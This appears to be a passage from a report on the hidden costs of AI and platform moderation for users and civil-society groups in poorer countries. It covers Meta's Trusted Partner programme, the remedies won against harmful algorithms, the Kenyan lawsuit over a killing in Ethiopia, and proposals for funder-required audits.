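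Some of the work will remain even if the models become excellent. A better language model does not lower the price of mobile data or update an eight-year-old Aadhaar photograph, and teachers in Karnataka and Telangana will still need lesson plans in different official formats. If a hospital requires a doctor to read every message, the doctor has the same number to read even if fewer contain errors, so greater accuracy saves time only if the hospital trusts the system enough to check less.

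### Do people gain overall?

Many people willingly put up with this work. Nearly four in five respondents in the alignment debt survey used AI every day, and 27% used a paid version. Oyemike and colleagues conclude that people use the tools because the tools are valuable despite fitting badly. In the ASHABot study by Meena and colleagues, health workers valued being able to ask privately about basic or sensitive matters they hesitated to raise with a supervisor. A worker who has to rephrase such a question twice may still be much better off than one who never asks it.

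*Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which about 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in rich ones. It also cites evidence that people in emerging markets use AI as a general problem-solver for informal work, small businesses and education. The trust figures suggest that users in poorer countries don't mostly regard AI as a burden, but they don't show that these users benefit from it, because people can trust a tool that misleads them.

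This reply is strong for a chatbot that people choose to use. The shopkeeper can stop when the trouble outweighs the help, so her continued use suggests that she benefits. But the burden may still matter. If she needs 15 minutes for an answer that a user in London gets in five, she gains less from the same product, and someone with a slower phone may gain nothing and give up. A fair test would time people on the same tasks with and without the tool, count the adaptation work, and include people who have stopped using the tool.

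The reply fails when people have no choice. Anganwadi workers scan faces because the ministry requires it, and supervisors threaten them with disciplinary action if they don't. Women queue for the scan because they need the food. Some women in Jharkhand came even when the centres had no rations to distribute, because staying away could get them removed from the list. The number of completed scans is therefore weak evidence of whether workers or mothers are better off. To find that out, the ministry would have to compare the fraud it has prevented with the hours, expenses and lost rations, but it has published no figure for the fraud.

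## Agreeing terms and pay for organisations that help technology companies

Organisations as well as individuals do unpaid work on technology companies' products. When a women's helpline reports a rape threat on Facebook, it does work that Facebook's owner, Meta, would otherwise have to pay for, and it funds that work from its own budget. Meta's Trusted Partner programme, in which selected organisations report dangerous posts on Facebook and Instagram, shows what such groups give, what they get back and what they should settle before helping.

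### How partners report posts that moderation has missed

Software catches a lot of harmful material. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. Software has more trouble detecting threats that only local people understand. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), a study of the programme, quotes a partner who reported posts that named a person and told readers to "go kiss him", which in that country meant "kill him". The partner explained this to Meta, which showed no interest.

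Human moderators have little time to notice such things. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, interviewed moderators who had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In a seven-hour day, that allows 25 to 36 seconds for each. Many also had to judge posts in dialects they did not speak.

In February 2023, 465 organisations covering 122 countries belonged to the programme, from small groups in war zones to international human rights organisations. Partners send reports by email from an address Meta has approved, or through a form in the app. Meta's escalations team ranks each report by urgency and may ask a native speaker or policy specialist for help. Meta then decides what to do and tells the partner. Partners also report hacked accounts, challenge wrongful removals and ask Meta to shut the accounts of people the authorities have detained.

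Under one rule, Meta removes false claims that expert partners have judged likely to contribute to imminent violence. But Meta still makes the final decision. One partner reported posts that falsely accused a man of belonging to the terrorist group ISIS, and Meta replied that they broke no rule. After the man was murdered, the partner wrote again with a link to the news, and Meta took the posts down.

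### What Internews found

Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, has belonged to the programme since at least 2018. In 2021 it proposed a joint review to Meta, which agreed but withdrew the following year. Internews carried out the review alone, using interviews, surveys and informal conversations with 24 partners from every major region, about 5% of the total.

Meta declined to tell its other partners about the review, so Internews could include only organisations it already knew. Organisations with complaints may have been keener to take part. Internews also belonged to the programme it was reviewing, and it receives money from Meta for other work. The study therefore shows that serious failures happened, but not how often.

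Almost all the partners interviewed had at some point waited more than a month for an answer, and more than a third had waited several months. On 21 June 2022, Internews itself reported posts inciting violence against LGBT people. Meta replied 232 days later that the posts broke no rule. Two partners had given up reporting. Another partner, which reported often, said most of its reports now got an answer within five days, but about a fifth took weeks or got no answer.

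Ukraine was the exception. After Russia invaded in 2022, Meta usually replied to partners there within 24 to 72 hours. Partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months for replies to similar reports about the Tigray war, which had killed far more civilians. From this, Internews argues that Meta could respond as quickly anywhere if it spent enough. The comparison rests on a handful of anonymous partners, but it shows that long waits were avoidable.

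Elsewhere, the partners who got the best service often bypassed the official channel and used WhatsApp or Signal to message Meta employees they knew. One partner began to get quick answers to its reports when Meta appointed a new contact who understood the country. Relying on personal contacts disadvantages groups that have none, and a partner can suddenly lose its better service if the employee leaves.

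Meta took 200 days to answer Internews's questions. It blamed the pandemic for poor service from 2019 to 2021 and said it generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days. It received about 1,000 escalations a month, or roughly two per partner. More than 50 people worked on the programme, but Meta did not say how much of their time they spent on it. Meta also argued that 24 partners did not give an accurate picture of the whole programme, and that badly prepared reports cause delays. Internews accepted the second point.

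That last objection is reasonable, but Meta had the figures that could have settled it and would not release them. It cited data protection laws, which prevent it from discussing action against particular users, but Internews pointed out that publishing an average response time would disclose nothing about any user.

### The Haiti case and the figures Meta has published since

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people in Haiti trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member. Someone in the video called for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found that the video had broken the rules on incitement, but that after such a long delay Meta should have left it up as newsworthy. In December 2023 the Board recommended that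 Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responds to partners.

Meta published its first figures in Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025).

| Measure | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
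| Pieces sent for further policy review | over 40 | over 600 |

Answering faster while handling four times as many reports is a real improvement. However, Internews sent the report that waited 232 days in the first of these two quarters, when the median was about one day. Both figures can be right, because a median does not show how long the slowest cases took. Meta does not say how long the longest wait was, how many reports it never answered, or whether the median includes unanswered reports.

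The number of slow responses may even have grown. If the percentages for cases also hold for pieces of content, about 3,700 pieces took more than five days in the 2022 quarter and about 9,300 in the 2024 quarter. Meta breaks the figures down by region, but "Africa" and "Europe" are too broad to show whether responses are now as fast for Ethiopia as for Ukraine.

### The programme in 2026

In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) says it removed more than 60,000 pieces of content as a result of the programme that year. If partners had reported at the mid-2024 rate throughout 2025, they would have sent about 197,000 pieces, and Meta would have removed about 30% of them. This estimate is rough because the number of reports may have changed and some partners were asking Meta to restore content. The report's section on the programme gives no response times, so readers cannot tell whether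 the improvement has continued.

Meta has meanwhile changed how it moderates everything else. Since January 2025 it has focused its automated systems on illegal and severe violations and waited for users to report less serious ones. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from an international network of digital rights groups, says that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, including jobs in platform safety. Reports in June said that it planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI.

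The effect on Trusted Partners is unknown. Better software could free Meta's remaining staff for the difficult cases that partners send, or there could be nobody left to read partners' reports. Sri Lanka shows the risk of having too few staff. Before the anti-Muslim riots of 2018, local groups reported inflammatory posts, but Facebook left most of their reports unaddressed, according to APC. A consultancy hired by Meta later found that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala at the time.

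### Groups that never agreed to help

Trusted Partners chose to join, but Amaranta, a Chilean organisation, had no such choice. It writes in the Centre for Development Policy and Practice collection that from 2023 it received more and more emails from victims of online abuse in Chile and other Spanish-speaking countries. When it looked for the cause, it discovered that an organisation providing services to Meta had recommended Amaranta as a partner for such cases without asking or telling it.

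Amaranta still receives new cases every week, some from Arab countries, including stolen identities and intimate pictures published without consent. It tries to answer every message, but does not say how many it receives or whether Meta knew about the recommendation. Victims who had got no help through Meta's own forms turned to a group with no contract, no extra staff and no power to remove a post.

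Other local groups have ended up in the same role. A study by Elswah and colleagues for the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington examined content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua over 18 months. It combined interviews with an online survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. About 67% of those surveyed had reported content they thought broke the rules, and many heard nothing back.

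In North Africa and among Kiswahili speakers, people then turned to local organisations, which passed their complaints to contacts at the companies. Some of these organisations run helplines. Their staff complained of slow replies or none, and the researchers could not tell how well this route still worked after the companies' layoffs. Many other countries have no such organisations.

Local researchers have also collected examples of speech in their own dialects, asked students and friends to label them, and built tools for detecting abuse. Few companies seem to have adopted this work, although it could reduce the number of posts that people have to report by hand.

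### Participation-washing, and reasons to take part anyway

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) argues that people already take part in machine learning on a huge scale by supplying data, correcting errors and smoothing over faults, often without consent, credit or pay. It warns against participation-washing and calls on companies to treat participation as work by asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering compensation.

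Their explanation of why companies don't pay fits the Trusted Partners well, although the paper does not discuss them. Technology companies expect to take a product into new countries without a matching rise in costs. But a system that works in one place needs correcting in another, and if the company has not budgeted for this, whoever is there has to do the work.

The charge of participation-washing is most convincing for Meta's consultations. Meta told Internews it had created the in-app form because partners said reporting by email was dangerous. A partner who had asked for such a tool said Meta consulted them only once it had a working prototype, and that they barely use it. Another partner had warned Meta that the weeks after an election would be the most dangerous. According to this partner, Meta stopped paying attention once the vote was over, and the partner had to report the resulting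 flood of false claims.

Organisations still have good reasons to join. A woman whose former husband has posted her address online cannot wait for Meta to hire more moderators, and a partner may get the post removed within a day. One partner called the channel both broken and "a lifeline". Partners can also influence larger decisions. In 2025 their warnings about escalating violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo led Meta to treat the conflict as a crisis under its emergency policy. Partners told Internews that Meta consulted them more than Google or Twitter did.

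Whether a group should take part depends largely on what would happen if it stopped. If Meta would then hire people to do the job, free help only delays a proper solution. If the posts would stay up, leaving hurts the people the group exists to protect. Facebook left gaps in its moderation in Myanmar and Sri Lanka for years, despite public criticism, so one small organisation leaving probably wouldn't change anything at Meta, but many partners leaving together might. Most of those interviewed were willing to carry on without pay, provided Meta made the channel work.

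### Who should pay

Having Meta pay seems the fairest option, because it benefits from the work and can afford it. Google paid the universities in PLACES for their students' testing, so such payments are practical. But a group may become reluctant to criticise a company that pays its salaries, and some partners told Internews they would refuse the money for this reason.

Meta says that since 2021 it has donated to roughly half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, choosing those that use the channel consistently. It insists that these grants are not payment for a service. None of the partners Internews interviewed had received one. If half of all eligible partners had grants, the chance that even 12 partners picked at random would all lack one would be about 1 in 4,000. However, the interviewees were not a random sample, and some may have received the money under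 another name.

A group that receives a discretionary grant knows that its income depends on pleasing the company, as an employee's does, but it has no contract to enforce. A fixed rate, published and open to every partner, would be better. Even then, Meta could end the programme, as it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025.

An independent fund could make organisations less dependent on the technology companies they help. Several companies would pay in according to their size, and a separate board would decide who gets the money, so that no company could punish a critic by withholding it. The board would need members from the groups that do the work, because funders have agendas too. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from community organisations about 14 AI partnerships. Funders and technology teams often pushed the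 organisations' own goals aside, and only two of the projects had reached deployment, though some were still under way. Companies would also need to commit money for several years at a time, or the fund would run out as soon as they lost interest.

Public money already pays for much of this work. Funders such as the European Commission, the United Nations Development Programme and the American aid agency USAID paid for projects run by the partners who reported most often. Internews estimates that millions of dollars in aid support the programme, but does not show its calculation. The estimate is plausible, since $2 million would be only about $4,300 for each of the 465 organisations. Public funding protects groups from pressure by Meta, but it makes taxpayers subsidise one of the world's richest companies. It can also expose groups to pressure from governments, some of which are behind the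 abuse that partners report. Aid is also unreliable, as the closure of USAID in 2025 showed.

Refusing to take part fully protects a group's independence and saves its staff time, but people who would have sought its help lose a way to reach the company. The group can still work from outside. CIVICUS Lens' *SOCIAL MEDIA* (2026) describes Repro Uncensored, which has documented thousands of cases of online censorship in more than 50 countries, helped get dozens of accounts restored and is involved in legal action against Meta in the Netherlands. Regulators can achieve more, at least where they can impose fines. The Express Tribune's *Meta makes it easier to report illegal content, avoids EU tech fine* (2026) reports that Meta improved its reporting system after the European Union charged it with breaking the law on content moderation.

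An independent fund would be the best of these options for most groups, but they cannot wait for one to be set up. Until then, a helpline that mainly handles individual cases can reasonably accept a fixed fee from the company. A group that investigates or sues the company should look for public or charitable funding instead of taking the company's money.

### Terms to settle before starting

A small organisation has little power to bargain with Meta, and only Meta knows who all the partners are. Groups in the same country or network can still agree on minimum terms and present them together. Meta has had a code of conduct for partners since 2022, and the groups can ask it to add Meta's own obligations to that code. If Meta refuses, each group can decide in advance how many hours it will give and what would make it stop helping.

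Pay should cover the time a group spends, whatever the company decides about each post. Paying for each removal would encourage groups to report too much and to avoid difficult cases. A helpline that sends ten reports a week, at 90 minutes each including time spent chasing a reply, would spend 780 hours a year on them. At $10 an hour, that is $7,800. Another $3,000 for counselling and digital security would bring the total to $10,800. Paying all 465 organisations this much would cost Meta about $5 million a year, and most would need less because they report far less often.

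The agreement should set a maximum response time as well as an average. Partners could ask for an answer within 24 hours when someone is in immediate danger and within five days otherwise. These limits are close to the response times Meta has achieved in Ukraine and says it expects in general. Each partner should be able to mark a case as urgent itself and should have a named contact and a deputy at the company. When the company rejects a report, it should give a reason and a way to appeal. It should also regularly tell each partner how long it took to answer that partner's reports and how many it left unanswered.

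Being named publicly can endanger a group in an authoritarian country, so each partner should choose whether the company may name it. If Meta wants to say publicly that it consulted a group, both sides should first approve a written record of what the group said. To prevent unexpected caseloads like Amaranta's, a company should never refer victims to an organisation, directly or through a contractor, without the organisation's written consent and an agreed limit on the number of referrals.

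Reports contain sensitive information about victims and the people who report on their behalf. The agreement should specify which of the company's employees can see this information, how long the company will keep it and whether it may be used to train AI. Some partners worry about access by Meta's public policy staff, who may also deal with the governments responsible for the threats. The organisation's staff should not have to report through their personal Facebook accounts. The organisation should keep its own log of what it sent and when, since this may be its only proof if the company fails to act.

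The group also needs a written right to publish response times, general findings and criticism without the company's approval, as long as it leaves out anything that could identify a victim. Internews could publish its study even after Meta pulled out, but it had to hide the names of everyone who took part.

Finally, either side should be able to leave with reasonable notice, perhaps three months, and the company should have to finish any open cases. A group should be free to leave at once if its staff are in danger. It should keep its records and still be paid for work it has already done. It will also need time to tell the people who rely on it where else they can go.

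## Turning findings into a remedy

Evidence about a deployed system can lead to four results that campaigners and journalists often confuse: publicity, redress for one person, correction of the system, and its withdrawal. For example, when Meta removes a post that a Trusted Partner has reported, the person the post threatened may be safer, but the software that spread it works as it did before. A headline about "holding Meta to account" would overstate what the partner achieved.

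### Telling the four results apart

If a newspaper puts the widow from the hill district on its front page, she gets publicity but still has no heating money. If the ministry then pays her, she has redress, but the software may keep rejecting her neighbours' claims. The ministry corrects the system if it changes the software so that one landmark can cover forty houses. It withdraws the system if it has clerks check the claims again, though it may still owe the other families last winter's money.

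| Result | What changes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | More people know about the harm | Look for coverage and official replies, and assume nothing else has changed |
| Redress for one person | Someone gets a payment, a restored benefit or an apology | Ask to see the new decision and the bank statement, including any back payments |
| Correction | The system treats similar cases differently | Follow new cases from people who never complained, and compare errors before and after |
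| Withdrawal | The operator stops using the system | Ask for proof that the contract has ended, find out what makes the decisions now, and look for the same product under another name |

A court can order two of these results at once, and each must be checked separately. In September 2026 a judge in Lagos ruled that Meta's contract with its users gave it no legal basis for profiling Nigerians on Facebook and Instagram. The company had eight weeks to comply, according to Rijo (2026), *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*. A bank record can confirm the $100,000 payment, but to confirm the correction, someone would have to test whether Meta still profiles Nigerian users now that the deadline has passed.

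Withdrawing an algorithm often leaves the people it has already harmed without a remedy. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes one that cut disabled people's home care hours in Arkansas. The state stopped using it after losing in court, and paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs. Hundreds of others with similar cuts got no compensation, and the outside organisation that had developed the algorithm paid nothing. In Idaho, by contrast, a settlement guaranteed the original care budgets to everyone whose support an algorithm had cut.

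A correction may also miss the main complaint. Jordan's Takaful programme uses an algorithm to allocate cash assistance to poor families. After people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing, the agency began using it to predict who was eligible instead of how much each family should get. The change answered one complaint, but an eligibility error can cost a family the whole payment.

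Even when one city really stops using a system, others may keep using it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica. Public records showed that the company had contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of them previously undisclosed.

### What came before 24 withdrawals

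These examples come from a collection of 40 algorithms that people had campaigned to stop. Johnson and colleagues started with research articles and reading lists on resisting harmful algorithms, went through three public incident databases, and asked activists and academics for more cases. Because American and European cases dominated, they also searched Google in English for cases elsewhere. They chose 40 that covered different fields and had enough public documentation, and stopped adding cases when no new themes emerged. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, and 16 were still in use.

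The campaigns tended to go through similar stages, though not always in the same order. Someone discovered the system or the harm, critics gathered evidence and spread it, and the owner argued with them or ignored them. Eventually the owner, a court or a legislature decided what to do about the system. In the aftermath, which Johnson and colleagues call the "death" phase, most owners did not reopen the decisions their systems had already made. British exam boards were an exception and used teachers' assessments to replace all the grades an algorithm had assigned.

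The time from finding to remedy varied widely. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating-disorder charity, giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then retracted the comment, and the charity announced the chatbot's closure two days after her post. In Pittsburgh, the public did not learn of a predictive policing pilot until about 20 months after it began. Students requested records and later gathered 3,600 signatures on a petition, and the city council banned the practice in September 2020, three and a half years after the pilot started. The city had already said the pilot was over, so the petition may not have ended it.

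Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that officials use on people who may not know about them. A chatbot is easy to switch off, but a welfare agency that stops using an algorithm has to train people to do the assessments. Press coverage also seemed to speed up withdrawal. Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, and during those two weeks a senator had asked the state about racial bias.

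Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Courts could force others to abandon theirs, but this took years, and the lawyers in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get their settlement.

The collection favours successful campaigns, because it could include only those that someone had written about, and people write more about victories. Its 24 withdrawals in 40 cases therefore don't show that pressure works 60% of the time. Suppose 500 campaigns take place and 50 succeed, a true success rate of 10%. If the press covers 40 of the successes and 27 of the 450 failures, a researcher who relies on the press will find 67 campaigns and a success rate of 60%. The counting rule also favours success, because it treats a product as abandoned if even one of its buyers had dropped it.

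The same problem weakens the finding about press coverage. Campaigns without coverage were unlikely to be in the collection, so it can't show how those campaigns usually end. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that owners may also have had reasons they did not disclose, such as cost or pressure from shareholders. They do not claim their list is complete, and they warn against treating the stages as a recipe.

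To measure how often challenges succeed, researchers would need a list of systems made before anyone knew the outcomes. They could take the Colombian register of more than 1,000 public-sector systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, record every complaint, lawsuit or campaign against a listed system, and check after five years which systems had changed. Until somebody does this, the 40 cases are useful mainly for showing what campaigners have tried and how system owners respond.

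### A killing in Ethiopia and a court in Kenya

The lawsuit over the death of Meareg Amare shows how hard it is for one family's account to change a global system. Meareg was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in northern Ethiopia. During the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links with the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. The posts also gave his department and home address, according to *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026).

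In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion article critical of Meta, Gathimba (2026) describes what followed. Users called the professor a "snake". Some complained that the posts would only warn him and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and it did nothing. In December 2022 he petitioned Kenya's High Court together with Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that defends the constitution. Other viral posts had falsely called Tekle an agent of the Tigrayan party, and he says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. Fortune (2022) reported that the petitioners wanted about $2 billion in restitution.

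As redress, the claimants want Meta to apologise and set up a fund for victims of violence incited on Facebook, including people who never sued. They also want it to change how it runs Facebook by no longer promoting viral hate, showing incitement to fewer people and hiring enough moderators who know the relevant languages. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that supports the case, lists these demands in *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*.

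The son's account can establish what people wrote, when he asked for help and what happened to his father. It cannot establish why so many people saw the posts, so the petitioners connect it to two claims about how Facebook works:

- **Ranking:** Facebook's software favours posts that get a strong reaction, so in wartime it spreads hateful accusations further than they would otherwise travel.
- **Moderation:** Meta employed too few people who could read and judge posts from Ethiopia, so dangerous ones stayed up.

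Meta has the best evidence on ranking. Its records could show how many people saw each post and how it reached them. If 50,000 people saw a post, of whom 5,000 followed its author and 45,000 received it as a recommendation, that would support the petitioners. If nearly all the viewers were followers, the software would have done little to spread it. Neither result would show whether the killers had seen the post. That matters most for compensation, because the demands about ranking and moderators concern a danger to everyone.

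Gathimba cites an internal document as evidence that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts, because removal could lower its measure of user engagement. Such a document could show that the company knew about the trade-off, but not what the software did with the posts about the professor.

Meta has so far mainly argued in court that the case does not belong in Kenya. It argued that Kenyan courts have no power over a company that is not registered there, and that the dispute is about Facebook's terms of service, which send such claims to American courts. On the substance, it has said publicly that it invests heavily in moderation and works with local experts.

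The country where a case is brought could decide its outcome. In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. An article on allAfrica describes a case in which the child of a man murdered in a Charleston church in 2015 claimed that Facebook's algorithm had promoted the material that radicalised the killer. An American appeals court held that a platform keeps its protection even when it recommends harmful content.

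On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to strike out the Kenyan petition. The court held that it had jurisdiction because Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi was operating when the petitioners filed. Meta told the court that the contractor, Sama, stopped this work in March 2023, three months after the filing, so the petitioners might have lost the argument if they had filed after that. The judge also found that the case raised questions important enough for a larger bench. According to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025), the file went to the Chief Justice, who appoints the judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal.

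The ruling decided that a Kenyan court may hear the case, but not whether Meta did anything wrong. Global Freedom of Expression's summary, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others* (2025), wrongly describes Tekle as the murdered man's son, so it is safer to read the judgment itself before citing it.

By August 2026, nearly four years after the filing, the court had not heard the main claims. The next hearing, scheduled for 12 November, would address the petitioners' request to add new evidence, which Meta opposed. The case has brought publicity and an important decision on jurisdiction, but the family has received no redress and no court has ordered Meta to change Facebook's ranking.

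American states got further than the Ethiopian petitioners. *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a suit by 29 states over products they called addictive to young people, and to limit how long and how late children in the United States can use its platforms. The states had wanted $200 billion, and the settlement does little about ranking in war zones. The states had public lawyers and a trial under way, while the Ethiopian petitioners were still arguing over procedure.

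### Should funders require audits?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want to avoid waiting for courts and new laws. Development banks, aid agencies and foundations pay for much of the AI used in poorer countries, and a funder can attach conditions to its next grant. They propose five:

- The project pays for independent evaluation out of its main budget, from design through to use, with closer scrutiny for systems that have more power over people.
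- Evaluators study what happens to people, with communities and local experts helping to establish the facts.
- The funder includes AI risks in its existing checks on applicants and its reviews of results.
- The contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the findings.
- Some of the money goes to open tools and test data that work with any company's model.

They add that people in the countries concerned should have the skills to do this work. Governments could include the same conditions in their own purchasing contracts.

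The condition on publication addresses a problem Galdon Clavell and Magaard have experienced themselves. In 2021 the Inter-American Development Bank published their audit of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse, so hospitals can read that it underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39. Their more alarming audit, of the child-welfare model, remains unpublished. Publication is only the first of the four results, and the auditors do not report whether Robot Laura's developer fixed the fault.

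As evidence that such conditions work, they point to medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration was compulsory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may explain part of the fall. Researchers also need journals more than most governments need a particular grant, so a funder would probably have less power than the editors did.

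The cost seems manageable. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, mostly through about a dozen institutions. They found no requirement for independent evaluation at any of these institutions. Setting aside 2% would provide $7 million to $12 million a year, enough for many small audits, though the authors' sister company could benefit from this spending.

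A more serious weakness is that the proposal covers only systems with an outside funder. It would miss Telangana's welfare software, which the state bought through a public tender, and Facebook's systems, which do not need a grant. Funders may also prefer to hide bad news about their own projects, as the unpublished audit suggests. A contract could reduce this risk by fixing a publication date, perhaps 90 days after delivery, and having someone other than the funder choose the auditor.

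Regulators could reach the systems that funders cannot, but many countries do not yet have effective regulators. Where governments had an active AI policy, Adams and colleagues found evidence that they were carrying it out in only 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. In Southern countries, 78% of the policies they counted were not binding, compared with 42% in the North. Their data end in September 2025, so they miss newer laws. Binding rules can also fail. New York City requires employers to publish annual bias audits of hiring software, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered had done so.

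Despite these failures, civil society cannot take the state's place. Adams and colleagues call for public registers, oversight bodies with enforcement powers, and ways for people to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy. They also want more money for independent groups. An association can show that thirty-nine refusals were wrong, but it cannot make the ministry pay, open its files or recheck every refusal in the country. Only 36 of the 135 countries in the index have working arrangements for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance, so in most places a group has no formal way even to hand over its evidence.

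Funders should adopt the five conditions now, because they can do so without a new law and most of the systems they pay for would otherwise go unexamined. They should also pay for regulators and legal aid, or nobody will enforce the published audits. Governments can start with purchasing. If Telangana's contract had given auditors a right to test the software, the vendor's ownership of the code would have been a much weaker reason for refusing them.

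### What the UN Global Dialogue produced

Some groups have taken their demands to the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, used their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to ask the UN to commit to ending "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South to build AI. They also asked it to commit to giving countries different responsibilities according to their circumstances, as climate agreements do; holding companies to account along the whole supply chain; making data rules fairer; and providing publicly funded computing power for the world.

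They seem to have obtained at most recognition. MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026), an open letter signed by 80 organisations and experts that October, credits the Dialogue and an earlier summit in New Delhi with bringing in more governments and groups and recognising the importance of shared standards. It mentions no binding commitment on any of the five demands, and still asks the UN to build agreement on a basic set of issues. Its signatories do not want a comprehensive treaty or a single global regulator. A shared standard might one day help a lawyer in a national court, but a group that needs a payment restored this year would do better to spend its time elsewhere.

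### Choosing a route

A group should decide which result it wants before choosing how to pursue it. The table gives a starting point, though local law may change the order.

| Remedy sought | Evidence needed | Route to try first | Risk to witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment or restored benefit for one person | The decision letter and documents that disprove its reasons | An appeal or the ombudsman, then a court | Moderate, because the operator must know who is complaining |
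| Correction | A pattern across many cases, or a test that others can repeat | The operator, then its funder or regulator, then the press | Low if the group can leave out names and identifying details |
| Compensation for many people | The same pattern, plus proof of a legal duty and of each person's loss | A joint or public-interest lawsuit | High, because the case may last years and opponents will question witnesses |
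| Withdrawal | Proof that the system is unlawful, or that fixing its errors would not end the harm | A press campaign for a consumer product, a court or legislature for a government system | Varies, but lower if an organisation can bring the case |

Deadlines may determine whether the appeal or the campaign comes first. The widow might have only a few weeks to appeal, while a campaign against the software can wait until the association has more cases. If the evidence is a single account, an appeal is usually the only realistic route anyway.

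When witnesses face serious danger, their safety should outweigh the strength of the case. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya in May 2022 over working conditions. Within about a month, according to Conflict of Laws, the companies' lawyers had asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press. About 80 non-profits publicly supported him, but a witness without an organisation behind them could not expect such support. Some legal systems let an organisation sue in its own name, so the case can continue if an individual has to withdraw. The Katiba Institute did this alongside the two Ethiopians.

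The operator may also offer to pay one person to stay silent. Johnson and colleagues found that owners were less likely to fix or abandon a system when they dealt with a complaint in private. The association may therefore want the widow to refuse, but she is the one without heating. The association should discuss such an offer with her before it starts, leave the decision to her, and collect enough other cases to carry on if she accepts.
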